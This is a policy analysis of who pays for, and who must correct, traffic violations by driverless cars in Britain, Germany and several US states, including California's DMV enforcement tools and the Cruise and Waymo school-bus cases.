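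A vehicle commits a "traffic infraction" if it does something that, with a person in control, would be an offence or make somebody liable to a penalty charge. Officials must assume that nothing can be proved about this imaginary person's state of mind, so they need not argue about what the software intended. British councils use penalty charges for parking and bus lanes, so a badly parked car can count as an infraction in the national scheme, provided that its driving system was engaged.

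After an infraction, the Secretary of State, the government minister in charge, can choose from several civil sanctions against the self-driving entity. A compliance notice requires it to take steps that make "similar traffic infractions" less likely. A redress notice requires it to put right or compensate for any loss or annoyance to other road users. The minister can also impose a monetary penalty. Even a single infraction allows the minister to vary, suspend or withdraw the vehicle's authorisation, although doing so over one bad turn would be wholly disproportionate.

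The minister cannuse the civil sanctions against the self-driving entity for an infraction "wholly caused" by the operator's failure to meet its licensing requirements, but can penalise the operator for that failure. The self-driving entity remains answerable if it also contributed to the infraction, for example if the operator sends a car to a forbidden stopping place and the software should have refused to stop there.

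None of this yet applies to a car on a British road. Ministers cannot authorise a vehicle until a statement of safety principles takes effect, and the government began consulting on a draft in June 2026 (UK government, *Automated vehicles*, 2026). The law firm CMS expects full implementation in the second half of 2027 (*UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*). A separate permit for driverless passenger services has been available since May 2026, but nobody had used it by September, according to Popa's *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (2026). The cars that the British developer Wayve runs with Uber have private hire licences, which require a human driver.

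### Germany's holder and technical supervisor

Since 2021, Germany's Road Traffic Act has allowed cars without a driver in approved areas. The main duties fall on the *Halter*, or holder, the person or company that keeps the vehicle for its own use and controls how it is used. A bank that only has legal title to the car is normally not the holder. The holder must maintain the driving system and make sure somebody carries out technical supervision.

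The technical supervisor, or *Technische Aufsicht*, is a person who can switch off the driving function and approve manoeuvres remotely. If a delivery van blocks the lane and the car could pass only by crossing a solid line, the car must put itself into a safe state, suggest a way to continue and send the supervisor enough information to decide. A named person therefore makes some decisions that an American driverless car might make alone.

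The supervisor is not the driver and doesn't have to watch the road all the time. This leaves a gap for minor offences, because German traffic fines normally punish the individual who drove, and a car that makes an illegal turn on its own has no such individual. Authorities can pursue the holder or supervisor for neglecting their own duties, but they must find that such neglect led to the turn. For parking violations, the holder ordinarily pays only the costs of the proceedings if officials cannot identify the driver. The vehicle could still lose its operating permit if repeated violations showed that it no longer met the technical conditions.

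The table compares these arrangements.

| Place | Moving violation | Parking ticket | Effect on permission to operate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | Authorisation holder, or the owner if there is none | Usually the registered owner | None unless serious injury is likely |
| Arizona | Whoever submitted the written statement | Usually the registered owner | None unless the car is mechanically unsafe and endangers people |
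| North Carolina | Registered owner | Usually the registered owner | None under the driverless vehicle section |
| Uniform Law Commission's model | Automated-driving provider | Provider if the car is driving itself, otherwise usually the owner | The agency can withdraw recognition |
| Britain, once in operation | Self-driving entity, if the minister acts | Keeper pays the charge, and the self-driving entity may face a sanction too | One infraction is a ground for suspension |
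| Germany | No driver to fine; holder and supervisor answer for their own duties | Holder may owe costs | Possible if the car no longer meets its permit conditions |

### A car stops in a bus lane

Suppose a finance company buys driverless taxis and leases them to a fleet operator, which uses another company's software. One taxi stops in a bus lane to pick up a passenger, and a full bus has to wait behind it.

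In North Carolina, the finance company pays if the cars are registered in its name. The penalty usually goes to the registered owner, whether the police treat the stop as a moving or a parking violation. The finance company doesn't control where the taxi stops, and can at most write stricter terms into the next lease.

In Texas, the fleet operator pays if it holds the authorisation and an officer cites the stop as a traffic violation. If the city issues an ordinary parking ticket instead, it may go to the finance company. The fleet operator can help prevent a repeat by moving the pick-up point around the corner or no longer serving that street, but it can't change how the software recognises a bus lane.

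In Britain, the council would send a penalty charge to the vehicle's keeper, and officials presume that the keeper is the person on the registration record. A leased taxi's keeper would normally be the fleet operator. Once the 2024 scheme is running, the same stop would also be a traffic infraction, and the minister could order the software company to make similar stops less likely. The minister may also require councils and police to report such incidents, which matters because collecting the charge does not notify the software company.

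Of these three places, only Britain has a rule that applies directly to the software company. Whether this matters depends partly on the contracts between the companies.

### How an indemnity moves the cost

An indemnity is a promise by one party to cover another's losses. The finance company's lease will probably require the fleet operator to reimburse it for any ticket. The operator may have a similar indemnity from the software company for tickets that its software causes. If both indemnities hold, the software company ends up paying for a ticket addressed to the finance company in North Carolina.

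Suppose five operators use the same software, and a fault makes their taxis stop in bus lanes a total of 40 times a month. If each stop results in a $150 ticket, the tickets add up to $72,000 a year, or $14,400 per operator. The software company could fix the fault for a one-time cost of $20,000. Each operator could instead avoid the affected streets, but would lose $24,000 a year in fares.

If the law fines the software company, the company should correct the fault, because the work pays for itself within four months. If the law fines the operators and they have no indemnity, each would rather pay its tickets than avoid the streets. None would pay $20,000 alone for the correction to save one year of tickets. They could split the cost at $4,000 each, but each would prefer that the other four paid. The taxis might therefore go on blocking buses, even though correcting the fault could leave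 everyone better off.

A full indemnity from the software company solves this by making the firm that can correct the fault pay for all the tickets. But suppliers often cap what they will pay. With a cap of $1,000 a year for each operator, the software company would owe only $5,000 a year, and correcting the fault would take four years to pay for itself.

An indemnity can also undo a sensible law that fines the software company. If the company is powerful enough to make its customers, the operators, reimburse the fines, the cost falls back on them. Courts in some countries refuse to enforce promises to cover certain penalties, especially for deliberate wrongdoing, but a regulator would be unwise to rely on this for a minor traffic fine.

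Orders are harder to pass on than fines. A software company can make a customer pay for the work that a British compliance notice requires, but it still has to make sure the work gets done. If the regulator restricts the cars until the fault is fixed, a contract can't lift the restriction. Regulators who worry about indemnities should therefore rely less on the size of a fine and more on orders to correct the problem.

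### Should the cheapest corrector pay?

The example supports a principle that the legal scholar Guido Calabresi made famous in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). He argued that the law should put the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply, whom he called the cheapest cost avoider. Applied to infractions, this means penalising whoever can correct the cause at least cost. For a software fault, that will usually be the developer, since one correction reaches every car.

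However, who can fix the problem most cheaply depends on the cause, which an officer beside the road can't see. The taxi might have stopped in the bus lane because its software misread the markings, because the operator had set a pick-up point there, or because the operator's depot had failed to clean a camera. If the city had let the markings fade, repainting them might be the cheapest fix, and no company should pay a penalty.

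Investigating each case would cost far more than a bus lane ticket, so it is more practical to choose a default recipient whom officials can identify immediately and who is likely to control the cause of the violation. That company can then recover the money if somebody else was at fault. Britain's scheme works roughly like this, with the self-driving entity as the default. North Carolina makes the vehicle's owner the default, who is just as easy to identify but much less likely to control the cause when the cars are leased.

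Under this principle, who should receive the penalty also depends on the time frame. An operator can keep its taxis off a street this afternoon, while a developer may need weeks to write and test a correction. A regulator may therefore need to order the operator to stop the violations now and the developer to remove their cause later. Which of them should pay the ticket then matters much less than giving each the order it can carry out.

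The party that can most easily correct the fault may be a small software firm that cannot pay a penalty or is about to close. The British Act addresses this by requiring a self-driving entity to be of "good financial standing" and capable of doing its job competently. The Texas statute requires liability insurance, which protects crash victims but does not assure the state that anyone can correct the software.

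The cheapest-corrector principle, which assigns the penalty to whoever can fix the problem at the lowest cost, is a good starting point. In most software cases, that is the developer. But the principle works badly as a rule for individual tickets. A city can reasonably send a parking charge to the owner for convenience, as long as somebody also tells the developer about the pattern of violations.

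### Penalising remote staff

Remote staff seem closest to a driver, but their jobs vary. A remote driver steers the car from a distance, while a remote assistant leaves the driving to the software and responds to its queries, such as whether the car may go round a parked lorry.

A remote driver who runs a red light should get a ticket much as any other driver would, because that person chose the manoeuvre and can choose differently next time. Germany has allowed remote driving on a trial basis since December 2025 and treats the person at the controls as the driver. The Uniform Law Commission excluded remote driving from its model law for a similar reason, leaving it to the ordinary rules for human drivers. A remote driver might still have a defence that a driver in the car would not, for instance if the video froze just before the junction.

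The best argument for penalising remote assistants personally is that some will be careless, and a fine paid by their employer may not change their habits. An assistant who approves an illegal turn without looking at the picture has made a real mistake. A company that always pays the fine might also pressure staff to clear stuck cars quickly and treat the occasional ticket as a business expense.

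The company decides how many cars each remote assistant handles, what they can see and how long they have to answer, and the assistant can't improve any of these. Fining assistants personally would also encourage them to refuse any request that carried a risk. A car might then block a lane for half an hour because nobody wanted to approve crossing a painted line. Fining an hourly worker could also be cheaper for the company than fixing software that keeps sending bad requests.

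The case against ticketing assistants is therefore stronger, except for those who knowingly approve something dangerous or hide what they did. The company should answer for ordinary mistakes and deal with careless employees through training and discipline.

### Privately owned driverless cars

Private ownership makes the problem harder because a family that buys a driverless car has to accept whatever software update arrives, whereas a fleet operator can at least negotiate with its supplier. Yet under the Texas rule, the owner of a private car receives the citation, even if they were asleep in the back seat when the car made an illegal turn. The Texas DMV's power to restrict authorised vehicles doesn't apply to these cars, because the state's authorisation scheme doesn't cover personal use.

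The result is the same in North Carolina, where a thousand owners might each pay once for the same software fault, and none would know about the others. Each would have too little at stake to sue the developer. Police and courts might treat the tickets as unrelated mistakes unless somebody compared them.

There is still a case for holding owners responsible for some violations. An owner can ignore a warning about a dirty sensor, refuse an update or tell the car to wait somewhere it obviously shouldn't. If every ticket went to the developer, owners would become careless about these things. The developer would also recover the cost by raising the price of the car, so careful owners would help pay for other owners' violations.

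The British Act gives the "user-in-charge", a person who sits where they could take control while the car drives itself, immunity from offences arising from the way the car drives. The immunity ends if the car has asked them to take over and the time allowed has run out. It doesn't cover unpaid tolls, or a parking offence where the user chose to get out and leave the car there. Someone who deliberately tampers with the system to use it outside its approved conditions also loses the immunity.

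British owners will not be able to send an empty car home unless a licensed operator oversees the journey. Using a car without either this oversight or a person in position to take control will be a criminal offence. An owner who wants a fully driverless car will therefore have to find a company willing to supervise it, and the regulator can contact that company if the empty car blocks a driveway.

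The Uniform Law Commission's model law would similarly let private buyers own and register their cars while the manufacturer acts as the legal driver. But manufacturers go out of business, and cars can last for decades. If the manufacturer dissolves or stops supporting the car, the state may suspend the car's registration. The state can issue a temporary registration for driving by hand, but that doesn't help an owner whose car has no steering wheel. Suspension is harsh on an owner who did nothing wrong, but if the car kept driving itself, nobody would be able to correct its next mistake.

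## What happens in California after an officer reports a driverless vehicle?

If the San Bruno officers stopped the same taxi today, they could fill in a notice of noncompliance, which goes to the developer and the DMV. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1777* (2024) created the notice, and the DMV settled the details in regulations it adopted on 28 April 2026.

The notice carries no fine. The DMV can question the developer, restrict its fleet or take away its permit, but it is not required to do any of these.

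### From the roadside to the DMV

The California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* describes the procedure for fleets that have moved beyond testing. The officer confirms that the driving system was engaged, names the state or local traffic rule the car allegedly broke, and records the date, time, location and number plate.

If the officer stopped the car, the officer leaves the notice with the registration and insurance papers inside it, or hands the notice to a company representative who comes to the scene. The developer has 72 hours from receiving the notice to send it to the DMV. If the officer didn't stop the car, for example because the officer was on foot and saw it run a red light, the officer must send copies to both the developer and the DMV within 72 hours of the incident.

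An officer can also mark the form for priority review if the car's driving suggested "a clear or potential danger or risk of injury to others". That cuts the developer's deadline to 24 hours.

Suppose officers leave a notice in a taxi just after midnight on Saturday, and an employee finds it at six that morning. If the clock starts when the employee finds it, the DMV should have the notice by six on Tuesday morning, or by six on Sunday morning if the officers asked for priority review. But the regulation doesn't explain whether a company "receives" a notice when the officer puts it in the car or when somebody picks it up. Officers can reduce the doubt by telling the remote operator about the notice during the stop, which the California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026), a memo to developers, mentions as an option.

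The California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), which legislators received that June, gives 1 January 2026 as the start date for notices, but the regulation and the DMV's memo both give 1 July. The overview also states that police need not send the DMV copies of notices, which is true only after a traffic stop.

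The committee still had good reason to worry about stops, because after one like San Bruno's, the DMV depends on the accused company to forward the accusation. The committee could not see how an officer would check that the company had done so. According to the memo, a company that files late may have its permit restricted, suspended or revoked. That penalty is severe for a missed deadline, but it won't deter a company that expects nobody to notice. Requiring officers to send the DMV a copy every time would solve this with little extra work.

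### What the DMV can ask

A notice is only an allegation. Under California's *Vehicle Code section 38752*, it creates no presumption that the vehicle is unsafe, and the developer can still contest what happened. But the deployment regulation doesn't set out a procedure for contesting a notice, so a developer that disagrees can presumably only tell the DMV why.

The DMV can ask for technical data about the incident, including camera footage, the car's speed and the software's braking and steering commands. It can also send a Preliminary Information Notice, which asks the developer to explain an incident or a type of incident. Reasons to send one include a notice of noncompliance, driving outside the operational design domain (the roads, areas, speeds, hours and weather in which the car is approved to operate), and a credible public report. Such a report can come from "publicly accessible platforms",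 so the San Bruno police department's Facebook post might have been enough.

In its reply, the developer may have to identify every incident of the same type, give the software version and describe what it has done to prevent a repeat. The request for similar incidents is probably the most useful part of the procedure, because an officer sees one car make one illegal turn, while the developer can search the records of the entire fleet. If the developer finds 40 similar turns at other junctions, the DMV knows the fault is in the software.

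The developer must make a good-faith effort to answer within a "reasonable time", which depends on the problem and on how much information the DMV requests. The DMV can set a shorter deadline if it believes there may be an imminent hazard. The regulation gives running a red light as an example of driving that might justify a shorter deadline.

The next step is a Request for Information, which can cover almost the same information. The DMV may ask for a description of the incident and "any contributing factors" in a Preliminary Information Notice, and for a "full description" and "all contributing factors" in a Request for Information, so the request seems intended for a closer investigation. However, the DMV doesn't have to send one before the other, and no number of notices requires it to send either.

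The DMV can restrict, suspend or revoke a developer's permit if the developer fails to answer these letters in time or gives incorrect or misleading information.

### Restricting, suspending or revoking a permit

Before the new regulations, the DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit, and it rarely did, which made it close to what Ayres and Braithwaite called a "benign big gun". The Assembly committee counted only two developers that the DMV had acted against. When the DMV wanted a milder measure in 2023, it had to get Cruise, General Motors' driverless taxi company, to agree to halve its fleet.

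The DMV can now impose an operational restriction, which limits a fleet without withdrawing its permit. It can reduce the number of cars in an area, shorten their hours or require a human on board. It can also narrow the operational design domain, for example by road type, as when California barred Waymo's cars from freeways in November 2026.

The DMV must ordinarily give 30 days' written notice before it restricts, suspends or revokes a permit. A developer that wants a hearing before the order takes effect must request one within ten days of receiving the order. If the DMV doesn't hold the hearing and reach a decision in time, it must postpone the order.

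The DMV can skip the 30 days if it determines that the fleet poses an "imminent hazard". The developer then has five days to request a hearing, which must take place within 21 days of the request, and the order remains in force in the meantime. This is much faster than the Texas procedure, but it gives the developer less protection because the DMV's director or one of its employees hears the case.

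The DMV can also act immediately if a developer misrepresents safety information, or if its cars are subject to an open federal recall of the driving system. While Waymo's recall over closed freeway lanes remains open, the DMV could in principle suspend every recalled car in California, a much broader response than keeping them off freeways.

These powers fit dangerous driving better than harmless infractions. The grounds for a 30-day order include lapsed insurance, false information, unanswered requests, breaches of the deployment rules and an "unreasonable risk" of an accident or injury. An illegal U-turn on an empty street doesn't obviously match any of them, even if repeated 50 times. Another section seems broad enough to cover such turns, since it lets the DMV use "incremental enforcement measures" to deal with whatever problem prompted the measures. But a hearing may consider only the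 listed grounds, so a developer could argue that the DMV had no basis for the restriction.

The DMV's strongest argument may come from the permit application, in which every applicant certifies that its system is designed to obey the Vehicle Code and local traffic rules, except when breaking them makes people safer. A long run of identical violations would be evidence that the certification was incorrect, and incorrect information is a listed ground for action against the permit. The developer could reply that a system designed to obey the rules will still break some of them. It might also point out that the "unreasonable risk" ground refers to vehicle "testing", although the regulation covers deployed vehicles.

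To have a restriction lifted, the developer submits data describing how it has addressed the deficiencies. The DMV must lift the restriction once it is satisfied. An enforcement pyramid needs to reward reform, and this process does, but the regulation sets no minimum number of test miles and no deadline for the DMV's decision.

### Where the steps fall on the pyramid

The table sets out the measures from mildest to most severe and includes the fine that California's procedure lacks.

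| Measure | Time limit | Place on the pyramid |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of noncompliance | Developer forwards it within 72 hours, or 24 for priority review | Base |
| Preliminary Information Notice | Developer answers within a reasonable time, or sooner if there may be an imminent hazard | Base |
| Request for Information | Developer answers within a reasonable time | Just above the base |
| Fine for the violation | None, because the DMV has no such fine | Missing from the middle |
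| Operational restriction | 30 days' notice, or immediate for an imminent hazard | Upper middle |
| Suspension | 30 days' notice, or immediate on certain grounds | Near the top |
| Revocation | 30 days' notice, or immediate on certain grounds | Top |

The DMV's procedure mentions neither the warning letter nor the civil fine in Ayres and Braithwaite's example. Its "incremental enforcement measures" could probably include a warning letter, but a fine is less likely, because the regulation doesn't set an amount for fines or a way to collect them.

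This leaves a large gap between asking a developer questions and taking some of its cars off the road. The DMV would hesitate to halve a fleet over minor violations, and developers would know it, but the DMV can also impose much smaller restrictions. It could forbid a fleet to turn left at one junction, or keep it out of a few streets around a school in the morning. The illegal turns would stop at once, and the developer would lose a little business until it fixed the fault. Small restrictions could therefore serve much of the purpose of a fine.

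Unlike points on a driver's record, notices do not trigger any consequence at a set number. A company with 300 notices is in the same legal position as one with three until the DMV decides otherwise. Neither the statute nor the deployment regulation requires the DMV to publish how many notices it receives or what it does about them, so a city that sends dozens may never learn whether anyone acted on them.

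### How the bill lost its ticketing power

Assembly Bill 1777 began as a way to ticket driverless cars. In April 2024, the Office of Assemblymember Phil Ting (2024), who wrote the bill, promised that police could cite them "just like a human behind the wheel".

Under the draft before the California Legislature on 16 May, police would have to cite the developer if the driver's seat was empty or the driving system was engaged. If a software error had caused the violation, the developer would have to correct the error within 60 days of a conviction or judgment.

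The Judicial Council, which makes policy for California's courts, objected to the plan. It called the plan "not operationally viable" in a letter of 2 August signed by its director of governmental affairs, Cory Jasperson. Jasperson (2024) explained in *Assembly Bill 1777 (Ting), as amended August 23, 2024* that traffic courts pursue unpaid fines with tools meant for individuals, such as suspending a driver's licence or taking money from wages. A developer might not learn of a ticket until the court was already acting on the developer's failure to appear. Meanwhile, the faulty car would stay on the road, and the court would receive more tickets for the same problem. The council preferred an administrative process run by the DMV.

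Ting removed the ticketing power on 23 August, about a week before the legislature's deadline, and the council dropped its opposition five days later. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that Ting argued tickets would just become a cost of doing business for billion-dollar companies. Ting also noted that companies don't get points on a record as drivers do, and wanted the DMV to receive data about what had gone wrong.

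The council's objection to sending companies through an unchanged traffic court was reasonable, but it didn't rule out fining them. Texas and Arizona issue citations to companies, and Californian cities already collect parking fines from Waymo. The legislature could have let the DMV impose a civil penalty, which would have kept the tickets out of traffic court while still making a notice cost the company money. Ting's point about the cost of doing business is stronger, although it depends on the size of the fine. The bill could also have addressed the lack of points by requiring the DMV to keep a record for each developer and act on it.

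Critics have mostly complained that the final law dropped the fine, but it also dropped the duty to correct software errors within 60 days, which may have been the greater loss. The 60 days would have started only after a conviction or judgment, so the remedy would have been slow, but it would have required fixing the particular fault that caused the violation. Developers now make only a general promise, when they apply for a permit, to update their software "as necessary to improve safety".

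### Fines for blocking first responders

Two years later, legislators did add a fine to the law, but for a different problem. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more, according to the Assembly committee. Emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold.

Under Assembly Bill 1777, developers have had to answer emergency officials' calls within 30 seconds since July 2026. An official can also tell a developer to clear an area, and the developer then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid it. This instruction works faster than anything the DMV can order, but officials can give it only in an emergency, so an officer can't use it to stop cars from making illegal turns at a quiet junction.

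Senate Bill 1246 adds the money. Governor Gavin Newsom approved it on 30 September 2026, and the penalties take effect on 1 July 2028. The official text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026), allows two civil penalties:

- up to $5,000 each time a developer breaks the rules on sending help, for instance by failing to dispatch a technician immediately when a car is blocking traffic or an emergency official asks for one
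- up to $10,000 for each commercial vehicle that obstructs or interferes with emergency or police operations for more than 30 minutes after an official requests a technician.

These are maximums, and a court can impose them only if a city attorney or county counsel sues. The court decides whether to impose a penalty after considering how serious the violation was, whether it was a repeat and whether the cause was outside the developer's control. The money goes to the city or county that sued. If a court found that 20 cars had each held up firefighters for long enough, it could impose at most $200,000 under the second penalty.

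The 30 minutes start when an official asks for a technician, so a taxi could block a fire engine for 25 minutes before the request and another 29 after it without exposing its developer to the larger penalty. Fire crews will therefore need to make the request early and record the time.

Senate Bill 1246 penalises a company for being slow to deal with a car stuck in the road. It doesn't fine the company for the mistake that left the car there, or for a violation such as an illegal U-turn. Traffic and parking enforcement staff are among the officials who can request a technician, so the $5,000 penalty could apply to a fairly ordinary blocked lane if the company doesn't send somebody promptly.

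The law also shows that California can fine developers outside traffic court. But a lawsuit is a poor way to handle individual small violations, since a city would easily spend more than $5,000 on lawyers.

### Should the DMV keep its discretion?

The DMV says it can now match its response to the problem. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes its restrictions as "targeted" and for use "when necessary for public safety". DMV director Steve Gordon argued that the rules support the industry's growth while making developers more accountable. The announcement also says police can now "cite" companies for moving violations, which is misleading because most readers would expect a citation to come with a fine.

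There are good reasons not to attach a fixed penalty to a fixed number of notices. Some police departments will issue many more than others, so the count will partly measure how readily local officers issue them. Training may widen these differences, because the police course that Senate Bill 1246 provides for, which covers how to issue a notice, will be voluntary. That part of the law also doesn't take effect until July 2028. A large fleet will collect more notices than a small one that drives equally well. And if ten notices brought an automatic suspension, a developer might contest every one, though the DMV would rather it spent that time fixing its software.

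The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, made a similar case against rigid rules in *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization*. It praised the DMV for revising its regulations carefully over three rounds of public comment and objected to legislators adding their own mandates.

The critics' main complaint is unfairness. Peter Finn of the Teamsters, the union that represents many commercial drivers, told Mission Local that ordinary Californians would love to get "a courtesy note instead of an expensive ticket". The union has an interest in slowing driverless cars down, but drivers who pay for their own illegal turns may well resent a company that doesn't. Aaron Peskin, then president of San Francisco's Board of Supervisors, thought the amended bill treated machines better than people, but called it a step in the right direction because the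 state would at least collect data.

Other critics asked what a notice would lead to. The bill didn't establish what would happen to a company that received a notice or failed to report one, according to the legislature's analysis, quoted by Jalopnik. Land Line, a trucking magazine, reported that the DMV would work out what penalties might follow. The DMV has since specified what happens when a company fails to report a notice. For the violation itself, it has listed the actions it can take but set no rule for choosing between them.

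The critics are right that this is too loose, although a fixed penalty isn't the only remedy. The legislature could require the DMV to respond but still let it choose how. For example, after several notices for the same manoeuvre, the DMV could be required to send a Preliminary Information Notice and to publish either the restriction it imposed or its reasons for not imposing one. A developer with a good explanation would lose very little, and the officers who wrote the notices would find out what the DMV did about them.

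## What have regulators done when violations continued?

California police have been able to send notices of noncompliance only since July 2026, so most evidence about persistent violations comes from regulators who had fewer options. The cases include Cruise's problems in San Francisco in 2023 and Waymo's problems with school buses in Austin, closed freeway lanes and emergency crews.

All of these violations were more dangerous than the U-turn in San Bruno. Passing a stopped school bus can kill a child, even though Austin punishes it with a ticket. These cases show what happens when a company gets a warning, announces a correction and then has the same problem again, but they can't show how a regulator would treat 50 harmless illegal turns.

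### Cruise in 2023

On 10 August 2023, the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses passenger services, allowed Cruise and Waymo to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. The next night, about ten Cruise cars stopped in the North Beach district and blocked traffic. Cruise blamed a music festival that had overloaded the mobile network. The city's fire department had already recorded dozens of cases of driverless cars getting in its way.

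On 17 August, a Cruise taxi collided with a fire engine on its way to an emergency, injuring the taxi's passenger. The next day, the DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet while officials investigated. Cruise agreed to run no more than 50 driverless cars by day and 150 at night.

This response was very fast, but halving a fleet doesn't correct the software. San Francisco could expect about half as many blocked streets because the fleet would drive less in total, but each remaining car was as likely to block a street as before.

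On 2 October, a human driver hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise staff met DMV officials the next day. The DMV later said that Cruise had shown it only the video up to the first stop, and that it had learned about the dragging from another agency. Cruise said it had played the whole video. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, concluded that staff had tried to play the whole video over a poor internet connection and had never mentioned the dragging to the officials.

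The DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing on 24 October, citing the danger to the public and the misrepresentation. Cruise stopped its driverless service nationwide two days later. In November it recalled 950 cars to change how they behave after a collision, and a year later General Motors stopped funding the taxi business. Cruise is the only company to have lost both permits, according to a California State Assembly briefing.

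The DMV could not yet order a restriction, so it needed Cruise's consent. Cruise agreed in August, probably because it knew the alternative was suspension, but the DMV could not have insisted on terms Cruise disliked, such as keeping its cars away from fire stations. After October, the DMV could have asked for another voluntary cut, but it no longer trusted Cruise.

An operational restriction, which the DMV can now impose, seems unlikely to have saved Cruise's permits. Ayres and Braithwaite's theory relies on the company telling the regulator what went wrong, and the DMV believed that Cruise had not. A regulator with every level of the pyramid available might still have gone straight to suspension. Cruise lost its permits over a serious injury and its disclosures about that injury, so the case is poor evidence that repeated minor violations can end a driverless service.

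### School buses in Austin

Texas drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. Austin's school district has cameras on its buses and mails a ticket to the registered owner of any car that passes illegally. Waymo is the registered owner of its cars, so it receives the tickets. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* reports 19 violations between 19 August 2025, the first day of school, and 14 November.

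The Austin district didn't recognise the pattern immediately. It reviewed its own footage because a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo going around a stopped bus while children were getting off, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo to file voluntary software recall*. The Atlanta incident also led the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) to open a preliminary evaluation, an early stage of a defect investigation, on 17 October.

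Waymo wrote to the district on 5 November to assure it that software updates were in place. Five more violations followed within ten days. In one, a car drove past a bus moments after a student had crossed in front of the car, while the student was still in the road.

In Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), a letter of 20 November, the district's lawyers described that incident and demanded that Waymo stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3:00 to 7:00 p.m. until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. The restriction was sensibly aimed at the hours when school buses run, but the district had no power to impose it. In 2017 Texas had barred cities from regulating driverless cars, and the state's own authorisation scheme had not started.

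Waymo refused. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company had finished updating its cars on 17 November and believed they now handled school buses better than human drivers did. Waymo filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles on 10 December, and another violation occurred the next day.

FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* lists four violations between 11 December and 12 January. The district's total was then 24, as School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* confirms. A fifth violation occurred on 14 January. The district had issued 25 tickets by early March, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). This suggests there had been no new violations for about seven weeks.

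The table shows these counts before and after each correction. The twentieth violation, which the district had counted by early December, is assumed to have come after the November update.

| Period | What had just happened | Violations | Per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 August to 5 November 2025 | School year began | 14 | 1.3 |
| 5 to 17 November | Waymo said updates were in place | 5 | 2.9 |
| 17 November to 10 December | Waymo finished updating its cars | 1 | 0.3 |
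| 10 December to 14 January 2026 | Waymo filed the recall | 5 | 1.0 |
| 15 January to early March | Federal crash investigators opened a case | 0 | 0 |

The update looked successful for three weeks and then much less so, and the data are too limited to show that it helped, let alone that it solved the problem. There were six violations in the roughly eight weeks from 17 November to 14 January, half the autumn rate of 1.5 a week, but schools were closed for about three of those weeks, at Thanksgiving and over the winter holidays. At the autumn rate, five weeks of school would have produced about eight violations. If violations occur at random, a fleet that had not improved would still record six or fewer about a third of the time.

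It is even harder to credit the recall with changing how the cars drove, because Waymo had already installed the software it covered by 17 November. The recall only formalized that correction, so there was no reason for the cars to drive differently on 11 December than on 9 December.

One of the later violations followed a human error that the table doesn't show. On 12 January, a Waymo stopped for a bus and asked a remote assistant in Michigan whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove on. The National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), adds that five other vehicles passed the same bus. The software had acted correctly until the assistant gave it the wrong answer, so Waymo also had to examine how it trained its staff and what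 they could see.

The tickets did not stop the violations in the autumn. Waymo paid every ticket on time, so someone at the company knew about them. Travis Pickford, the assistant chief of the district's police, told The Texas Tribune that human drivers tend not to reoffend after getting a ticket, whereas "the Waymos were not learning". He said that about 98 percent of the drivers ticketed in the first semester did not receive a second ticket.

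That comparison is not entirely fair. Most people seldom encounter a stopped school bus, so most would avoid a second ticket within a few months even if they had learned nothing from the first. Waymo's fleet is on the road all day in many places at once. If the district counted each car separately, as it does each person, Waymo might also have very few repeat offenders. But Pickford was right about the developer, because one company received all 25 tickets and could have changed every car after the first ticket.

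The seven quiet weeks that began in mid-January are hard to explain. Waymo had been receiving tickets since the autumn and the recall was a month old, so neither accounts for the timing. In December Waymo had collected data on the district's buses, apparently to help its cars recognise the signals, and an improvement based on that data may have reached the cars in January. The safety board also opened its investigation on 23 January (Education Week, 2026), although it can only recommend changes. The quiet period could also be partly luck.

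NHTSA's count is less encouraging. On 6 November 2026 the agency opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether the remedy in an earlier recall was adequate. It said that most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025. In Austin, by contrast, 19 of the 25 incidents happened before that date.

Both can be right if the federal figure includes many incidents outside Austin, or incidents that Waymo reported but nobody ticketed. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that the agency's filing lists only eight citations from the Austin district and keeps the totals confidential. Without those totals, or the number of times Waymo's cars encountered a stopped school bus, outsiders can't tell whether the cars got worse or drove more. Waymo says it has received no citations since March.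 That is encouraging, but a citation requires a camera or a police officer, and many buses have neither nearby.

### Recalls as a way of enforcing traffic rules

Congress designed recalls for faulty parts. A company that finds a safety defect in its vehicles must tell NHTSA within five working days and fix the defect for free. If a company refuses, NHTSA can investigate and eventually order a recall, but companies usually file one before NHTSA orders it.

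A recall suits a software fault better than a ticket does, because it goes to the developer and covers every vehicle with the fault. It also requires the company to describe the defect in a public document. After Waymo told NHTSA that its software could make a car pass a school bus, the company could no longer treat each new violation as an isolated mistake, and the agency could ask whether the remedy had worked.

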